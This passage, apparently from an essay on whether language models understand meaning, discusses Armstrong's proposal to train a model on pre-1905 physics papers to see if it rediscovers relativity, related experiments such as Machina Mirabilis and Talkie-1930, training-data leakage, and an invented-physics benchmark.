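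Later systems have exceeded the forecast in at least one field, research mathematics, where they were producing new results by 2026. This counts against a plateau near human ability, but it doesn't directly test Armstrong's claim about text predictors, because developers now also train these systems on images and use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions instead of predictions of what somebody wrote. Armstrong listed reinforcement learning among the pressures that could push a program towards a better model. Success in mathematics is also weak evidence about whether "snow" is grounded, because a program can check a proof without any contact with the world.

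Armstrong proposed training a model on all the physics papers written up to 1904 and testing whether it can derive special and general relativity. He suggested perhaps leaving out the papers of Hendrik Lorentz, whose work came close to special relativity. He said he would be "extremely surprised, and mildly terrified" if the model succeeded, because it would have to understand physics in a grounded way.

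Researchers have begun to build models that could take tests like this. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes an experiment called Machina Mirabilis, in which Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on text from before 1900. He used about 22 billion tokens from library collections and American newspapers. Vafa and colleagues trained their transformer on nearly as many tokens, 20 billion, about orbits alone, and it didn't find Newton's law. If a model as small as Hla's failed to find relativity, we could conclude very little about larger ones.

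A later cutoff gives a model more text to learn from, but that text may include the answer. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?* reports on Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model that Alec Radford, David Duvenaud and Nick Levine's team trained on English texts published before 1931. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and general relativity in 1915, so the training data could cover both. The model is more useful for studying how well language models can anticipate events and inventions after their cutoff. The team also had to deal with modern information leaking into the training data. A recent introduction to an old book, for example, would spoil Armstrong's test if it mentioned Einstein.

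Even a clean test would be too hard to measure understanding. Thousands of physicists had access to the same papers in 1904, and hardly any of them came close to relativity, though they certainly understood what "mass" and "light" meant. One reader of Armstrong's essay objected that a model might understand language as well as people do and still be unable to invent a theory. Another defended Armstrong by comparing such a model to a student who has memorised the formulas of calculus but can't derive them. The comparison is unfair because most people who understood physics couldn't have passed the test either.

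In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) proposes a test closer to this. A model has to reason about an invented physics that differs from our own, so remembering textbook problems won't help it. It must infer the rules, formulate them, use them to make predictions and then review its work. Scoring these stages separately shows where the reasoning fails, which a final answer alone would not. The invented physics serves the same purpose as the imaginary island in the study of blind and sighted people, but the model learns about the invented world through text, as it did about ours. Passing would be good evidence that the language model can build and use a model of how things behave, but Harnad could still say that its words were not connected to anything.
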